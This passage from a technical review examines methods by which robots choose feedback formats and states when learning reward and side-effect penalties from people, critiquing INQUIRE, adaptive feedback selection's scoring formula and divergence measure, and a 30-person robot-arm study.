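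The logarithm also understates the effort that demanding formats require. In the wool and doormat example, the demonstration scores 1.5 / ln 20 = 0.50 and the comparison 1 / ln 10 = 0.43, so INQUIRE would request the demonstration even though the comparison gives more information per unit of effort. If the designer measured the same effort in larger units, so that the values were 4 and 2, the scores would be 1.08 and 1.44 and INQUIRE would request the comparison. An effort value of exactly 1 would make the robot divide by zero.

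In later simulations, Callaghan found that demonstrations alone often did as well as choosing between formats. The teacher and learner each represented the reward in one of three ways, giving nine pairings. After 20 queries on the pizza task with six features, the learner that used only demonstrations had the higher average score in six pairings, tied in two and lost in one. Many of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. The learner that chose between formats did not account for the effort of giving feedback, so the result doesn't show that 20 demonstrations would be worth an owner's time.

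Eleven people then taught simulated agents, but the study compared reward representations rather than ways of choosing a format. It did show how much a practical shortcut can affect which format a learner requests. On the landing task, the learners almost always requested demonstrations in simulation but requested a wider mix of formats from people, apparently because Callaghan had saved time by using a stored set of 2,200 flights instead of generating new ones.

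### Adaptive feedback selection

INQUIRE cannot choose the state in which it asks. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* proposes *adaptive feedback selection*, which learns a side-effect penalty and chooses both the states and the format:

1. The robot groups states with similar features, since these are likely to involve similar damage.
2. It samples a batch of N critical states. Each group initially gets an equal share. Later, a group gets a larger share if the owner's latest labels there differed more from the robot's earlier predictions.
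3. It scores every format and picks the one with the highest score.
4. It asks for feedback in that format in all N states.
5. If the owner answers, the robot converts the answers into severity labels, retrains its random forest and updates the format's record.
6. It subtracts the format's cost from its budget, even if the owner didn't answer. It stops when the budget runs out or its predictions closely match the labels.

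For example, suppose N is 10 and the differences in three groups average 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. The groups' shares are about 6.7, 2.2 and 1.1 states. The robot rounds these down to 6, 2 and 1, and gives the remaining state to the first group. Every group gets at least one state, so the robot keeps checking places where its predictions have been right.

The simulations made it easy to group states. In the navigation task, the features allowed only three kinds of state: concrete, grass, and grass with a puddle. Driving over these causes no damage, mild damage and severe damage respectively, so three groups matched the three severity labels exactly. Groups of states in a furnished house are unlikely to match severity labels so closely.

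### How the robot scores a format

The score for format f is

ψ(f) / (V_f × C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the owner answers in format f, and C(f) is the cost of an answer. V_f is the average divergence between the owner's labels and the forest's predictions after the robot last learned from that format. The second term is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used. It depends on the current round number, t, and the number of times the owner has answered in that format, n_f. The small constant ε prevents division by zero in the bonus.

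The paper calls V_f the format's information gain and says the robot maximises it, but the score divides by V_f. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) explain why in a workshop version of the work, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. A low divergence after retraining means the forest has learned what it can from the labels, so the gain is the inverse of V_f.

An invented example for round 10 shows how the parts combine:

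| | Approval | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an answer, ψ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cost, C | 1 | 3 |
| Divergence after retraining, V | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ψ / (V × C) | 3.60 | 3.33 |
| Answers so far, n | 8 | 1 |
| Bonus | 0.54 | 1.52 |
| Score | 4.14 | 4.85 |

The robot requests a correction because it has tried that format only once. As with INQUIRE, the choice depends on the units used for cost. If the costs were 0.1 and 0.3, the first term would be ten times as large, the bonus would have little effect, and the robot would request approval.

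The formula also needs two repairs before anyone could use it. V_f starts at 0 for every format, so the first term initially divides by zero, which ε does not prevent. Having the robot try each format once could fix this. A worse problem arises if the owner never answers in some format. The n_f for that format stays at 0, so from the second round its bonus is enormous, and the robot keeps requesting that format until the budget is gone. Counting requests instead of answers would prevent this.

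### A worked example of the divergence

To compare labels with predictions, the robot calculates the share of a state's actions at each severity. In the paper's example of a state with four actions, the forest at first predicts no damage from any of them, so the predicted shares of none, mild and severe are (1, 0, 0). After the person rejects one action, the observed shares are (0.75, 0, 0.25).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

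0.75 × ln(0.75 / 1) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0)

The second term is infinite, because the forest gave no probability to something that happened. The robot therefore has to smooth the prediction by replacing its zeros with small numbers. If it uses (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the divergence is

0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.98) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.01) = −0.20 + 0.80 = 0.60

With (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the apparent surprise is 1.17. The main text gives no rule for smoothing, though the choice of smoothing nearly doubles the apparent surprise and could change how many questions the robot asks in each group.

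The person also labelled only one of the four actions. The other three count as harmless by the robot's starting assumption, so three quarters of the "observed" shares weren't observed. The journal version of the algorithm instead starts unlabelled actions with random severities, which doesn't match its own example.

### Learning or mere agreement

The robot doesn't know the true penalties, so the divergence compares the forest with the labels the robot has collected. A low divergence means the forest agrees with those labels, but it may still have learned the wrong penalty.

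In the example, the retrained forest also predicts mild damage from a second action. The predicted shares become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the divergence from the observed shares is 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.5) = 0.30. If this prediction is right, the forest has generalised correctly, but the divergence still penalises it. A forest that only copied the recorded labels would have had a divergence of 0.

The divergence can also miss errors, because the shares don't show which action has which label. Suppose the owner says that pushing forward ruins the rug and the other three actions are safe, while the robot predicts that only pushing right ruins it. Both sets of shares are (0.75, 0, 0.25), so the divergence is 0 although the robot is wrong about two actions. If this happened in every state, the stopping rule would end the questions.

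A feedback format can score highly without teaching the robot anything. For example, if the robot asks for approval in an empty hallway, the owner says yes every time, the forest already predicts that answer, and V_f falls to 0. Corrections can score highly for a similar reason if the forest learns to predict their false labels accurately. Choosing critical states partly offsets the first problem, because the robot asks more often where its earlier predictions were wrong, but it doesn't address the false labels.

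A better check would set aside some of the owner's answers, preferably severity labels for single actions, and measure how much each round of feedback improved the forest's predictions of those answers. This would use some of the budget, but it would favor formats that help the robot predict damage over formats that are easy to fit.

### Results in simulation

The researchers tested the method on navigation, vase and box-pushing tasks, with simulated people who chose only among safe actions. At each budget they tried, it caused about as much damage as the best alternative, or less. The alternatives included always choosing the least demanding format, always choosing the one the person was most likely to answer, and picking states at random. Another, based on the work of Ghosal and colleagues, estimates the person's rationality coefficient and picks the format with the highest expected gain.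 When the robot stopped asking as soon as the divergence was low, it used fewer queries than the full budget of 400 and did about as little damage.

The paper concludes that the method did not substantially affect performance on the task. Its figures for the average cost of finishing the task don't support that:

| Agent | Navigation | Vase | Box-pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
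| Rationality-based baseline | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Knows the true penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

Adaptive selection raised the navigation cost by 79% compared with the agent that never asked. Some of that increase was needed to avoid damage, since the cost was also 42% higher for the agent with perfect knowledge. The rest suggests that the learned penalty sent the robot on unnecessary detours. The earlier version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* reports 49.2 for adaptive selection on navigation and 63.0 on the vase task, while its figures for the other three agents match the table. So the method's cost seems to vary a lot between sets of runs.

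That version also compares single formats. Corrections reduced damage with the fewest queries. Approval needed many more, and adding severities made little difference. Approval and ranking both did much better when combined with corrections, which supports mixing formats but doesn't show that the scoring formula finds the best mix.

### The robot-arm study

In the robot-arm study, each of the 30 participants taught the arm to avoid collisions four times, each time with a different method of choosing queries. The order of the methods varied between participants. After each method, the arm carried out what it had learned.

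| How the robot chose its queries | Mean penalty | Standard error | Workload (1–7) | Competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 | 1.21 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Rationality-based baseline | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 | 1.57 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* takes these penalties as confirmation that the method reduces side effects, but its main text reports no significance test for them. As a rough check, the full method beat the last two conditions by about 7 and 8 points, which is several standard errors and unlikely to be chance. Choosing the states and choosing the formats therefore both seem to have helped.

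The advantage over the rationality-based baseline is much less certain. The baseline's standard error of 0.00 means that its penalty was 5 for every participant. That is the penalty for one mild collision, so the arm probably caused the same collision whatever people had taught it. Because the baseline never varied, the standard error of the difference is also 1.21. The difference itself is only 1.17, so it could easily be due to chance.

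The average also includes some bad results. If the standard error was calculated across the 30 participants, at least one person's robot must have had a penalty of about 15 with the full method, three times the baseline's. An owner might prefer a robot that reliably causes one mild collision to one that usually causes none but occasionally breaks several things.

The evidence on people's experience is mixed too. They rated the robot significantly more competent with the full method than in the last two conditions, but about as competent as with the baseline. The only significant difference in workload was between random states and the baseline (p = 0.033), so the study doesn't show that the full method made teaching easier than any alternative.

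Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well the robot's choices of format and state matched their own. The ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. With the full method, they averaged 3.79 for formats and 3.14 for states. The paper cites this as evidence that people found the queries relevant, but both averages are below the midpoint of 4, and the lower one means that people leaned towards disagreeing that the robot had asked about the states they considered important.

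It is unclear from *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* whether people came to trust the robot more. The text reports that their ratings of its ability to act safely rose after it learned with the full method, but the figure description, which the publisher produced with AI assistance, reports that trust fell in all four conditions. The text is probably more reliable, because the description also contradicts it on workload. The description gives corrections and rankings the lower workload scores, whereas the text gives approval the lowest. However, the text includes no trust scores to confirm the rise.

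### Assumptions about the person

The method assumes accurate answers, and the paper leaves biased feedback for future work. The score can favor biased feedback, because consistent errors are easy to fit. If an owner always overlooked the same stain, V_f would be low, which would favor requesting the same format again.

The robot also needs values for ψ and C in advance. In the robot-arm study, participants had only four practice queries before rating how likely they were to respond in each format and how much effort it took. The method then treats these values as constant, although an owner who is happy to correct a robot at first may tire of it after an hour. The robot could update ψ by tracking which requests the owner ignores.

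The values don't depend on the state either. This conflicts with the paper's motivating example, in which a person will give detailed corrections near a fragile vase but only quick approvals during routine movements. The method can't follow that preference within a round because it uses one format for the whole batch of critical states. It could if it scored each combination of format and group of states separately, but it would then have fewer answers to estimate each score from.

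Finally, the method works only with discrete states. The arm moved between cells marked with tape on a table. Continuous positions and many features would make it harder to group states and estimate the divergence, and harder for people to give feedback on single states.

### Other selection methods from 2026

Several later papers improve how questions are chosen but don't address the choice between feedback formats. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) notes that extra types of feedback can speed up learning but demand more mental effort from people. It uses only comparisons and changes the model of how people respond to them, which gives people no extra work.

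*Asking Smarter Questions* also uses only comparisons, and aims them at features that a person's earlier teaching left unclear. The robot's initial belief is uncertain about those features, so the questions with the highest expected gain tend to be about them. The robot also explains which features the person should attend to. In simulation, the better initial belief improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a study with people, the initial belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better still. This suggests that a robot should consider how it words a request as well as which format it chooses, since a clear explanation can make the same format more informative.

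*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* examines how a teacher can choose both the feedback and the environments in which to give it, as an owner might do by blocking the route without side effects before a demonstration.
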